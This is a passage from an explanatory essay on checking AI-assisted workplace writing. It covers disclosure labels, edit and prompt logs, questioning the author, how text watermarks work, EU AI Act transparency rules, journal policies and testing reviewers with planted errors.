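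Disclosure takes almost no effort, but the writer has to remember what the AI contributed and be willing to say so despite the likely loss of trust. It may also leave out what the reader most wants to know. The people Farooq and colleagues interviewed took a disclosure of AI use as information about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. Readers can't tell that from "Written with AI". A note such as "I used a chatbot for the wording and checked the figures against the March records" tells them what was reviewed, and a manager can test it by looking at the same records.

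An AI label also won't necessarily protect readers from a weak argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that messages changed people's opinions about as much with the label as without it.

Oversight can rest on provenance records, which are made during writing and so don't rely on memory. An edit history can show that a paragraph arrived in a single paste, and a prompt log shows what the writer asked for and what the model supplied. In the study by Khojah and colleagues, each AI label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it. Some checked whether the code did what the programmer had asked for, and others read the prompt to understand what the code was for.

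A log could help the manager in a similar way by showing that the employee gave the chatbot a note about the two drivers who left the northern depot, but nothing about other firms. The remark that depots across the industry are short of drivers must then have come from the model, so the manager would know to ask for a source.

These records need software to keep them and someone to read them. They are also easy to avoid, for instance by using a chatbot on a phone and typing out its answer. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a log since it was signed, but not that the log is complete. An employer that stores every draft and prompt is also monitoring its staff closely, which may push them towards tools that leave no record.

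**Asking the author.** The manager can ask the employee to explain her reasoning, for instance why she thinks the southern depot can spare a driver. This needs no software, and it works even when she has put the chatbot's ideas in her own words. It would also have exposed the designers in the study by Ma and colleagues who handed in complete notebooks they couldn't explain.

Asking an employee to explain her report tests whether she understands it, but she can understand and sincerely defend a false claim. She could also prepare by asking a chatbot for likely questions and answers. Someone who did all the work herself may explain it badly because she is nervous. Her manager therefore learns most from questions whose answers he can check, such as which records she used.

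### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the AI company adds while the model is writing. Tewari (2025), in *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good…*, explains that someone with a secret key can verify that the pattern is there instead of guessing from the style.

In one common watermark design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two halves before the model picks each token. The division looks random to anyone without the key. The software then makes the tokens in one half, the "green" list, slightly more probable. Readers don't notice, because several words would usually fit. To check a text, a program with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

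About half the tokens in a text without the watermark should be green. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, the text almost certainly has the watermark, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one in ten million texts. In a text of only 50 tokens, chance would produce the same 70% share in about one in 300 texts. If the employee replaces half the words in the 200-token text, the green share falls to 60% or lower, which makes the evidence no stronger than for the 50-token text.

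A major advantage of watermarks over ordinary detectors is that people who write in a conventional style, or in a second language, are no more likely than anyone else to produce the pattern by chance. However, Tewari notes that watermarking depends on AI companies' cooperation and works only on text from models with the watermark switched on. An employee can avoid the watermark by using a different model or having one reword the text. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model chose the words, so the manager would still have to check the claims.

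Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to add machine-readable marks that make AI-generated content detectable, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The duty began in August 2026 for new systems. Those already on the market had until 2 December, according to a European Commission (2026) press release, so it is too early to say how well the marks survive ordinary editing. The guidelines exempt some uses, such as standard editing, so a report that a chatbot has only polished may carry no mark.

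### A person who answers for the result

Someone has to decide whether the report is good enough to send, however the manager checks it. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, call the effort behind this decision "release work". They interviewed 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, who said producing a draft with AI was rarely the hard part. Before a draft went to a client, they checked it against the standards of their field and looked for real sources when the AI's references failed. They also kept some tasks away from AI.

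The interviews took place in 2023, when models were much weaker than today's, and nobody observed how carefully these people checked. But they had good reason to be careful, because those who used the tools often had to answer to the client themselves. At the delivery firm, the employee uses the chatbot and the manager approves the report, so each can assume that the other has checked it.

Naming one responsible person removes this ambiguity, but only if that person has the knowledge, time and power to act. If looking up a claim takes three minutes, a manager with two hours for 100 reports can't check even one claim in each. Making him responsible would give the firm someone to blame, but many of the reports would still go unchecked.

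### What the rules require

Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission (2026) sets out its interpretation in guidelines of 20 July. Reviewers must know the subject, deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't count. If anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies. The public should also be able to easily find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

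The report on late orders falls outside this rule because the Commission doesn't regard internal documents or private professional correspondence as published. It gives a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client as an example of text that needs no label. An AI-altered report for investors on a listed company's website would need a label unless somebody had properly reviewed it. The law therefore leaves most delegated office work to employers' own policies.

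Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. An ordinary chatbot that helps with a report on late orders wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

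Medical journals are stricter about disclosure than the EU rule, which doesn't require it after a proper review. They expect authors to check the text and disclose the AI as well. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, began asking authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. It also said that the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, and that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work.

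The EU's approach rewards checking, which probably protects readers better than a label does. But a publisher that expects a label to reduce readers' trust also has a reason to claim that it reviewed the text when somebody only glanced at it.

### What counts as a review if nothing changes?

People often approve AI drafts with few changes or none, as the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues did. The number of changes doesn't show how carefully they reviewed a draft, because a good draft may need none, and a reviewer can rewrite many sentences without checking any facts. The Commission's definition sensibly depends on whether the reviewer engaged with the substance, but an outsider can't tell that from the finished text.

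An organisation could test its reviewers by planting errors, as Litvak did with AI systems. Suppose a reviewer corrects errors in six of 100 AI drafts and approves the rest. If she catches nine out of ten planted errors, the drafts were probably good, and she missed about one faulty draft. If she catches only three out of ten, about 20 drafts were probably faulty, and she approved 14 of them.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, which will be wrong if real errors are easier or harder to find than the planted ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely his planted errors resemble those in real papers. The organisation must also remove the planted errors before anything goes out. Even so, it learns much more from this test than from a signature or a count of edits.

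The Commission's refusal to count automated review is harder to defend on accuracy alone. Several AI systems together found 93 of Litvak's 100 errors, and a tired human reviewer might well find fewer. The better argument for requiring a person is that someone must be accountable for the decision to publish. The guidelines don't stop that person from using AI to find possible errors, as long as they judge the substance themselves.

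### Does it matter who wrote it?

For some texts, authorship clearly matters in itself, not only as a means of finding errors or assigning responsibility. An examiner uses an exam essay only as evidence of what the student can do, so an excellent essay by a chatbot is worthless for that purpose. A witness statement should convey what one person saw and how sure they are, and AI wording can make a hesitant witness sound certain. In a personal apology, the effort of finding the words is part of what the other person hopes to receive.

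The teachers in Pakistan made similar distinctions. Eleven of the 13 didn't use AI to encourage or emotionally support students. Several government-school teachers didn't use it to mark quizzes either, although their answer keys would have made the results easy to check. They expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort.

On the other hand, someone who reads a storm warning or a report on late orders mainly needs it to be accurate, and needs someone to correct it if it isn't. A rule aimed only at AI text could have missed most of the errors in the West Midlands Police report. Focusing on authorship can also be unfair to people who know their subject but struggle to write about it, perhaps because they are using a second language.

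Readers often can't check a text's content, so they may need to know who wrote it to decide how far to trust it. This is a good reason to disclose AI use when nobody has checked the text, but a weaker one once a competent person has checked it and taken responsibility for it. Exams are different because the examiner needs to know who wrote the answers, and checking them doesn't show that.

It therefore helps to ask whether the reader would still care who wrote the report after learning that every statement was correct and nothing important was missing. The customer waiting for late orders probably wouldn't, but the manager might if he also uses the report to decide whether the employee is ready to run a depot. For that decision he needs evidence of her own judgement, and he would learn more from half an hour with her and the delivery records than from trying to work out which sentences she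 wrote.
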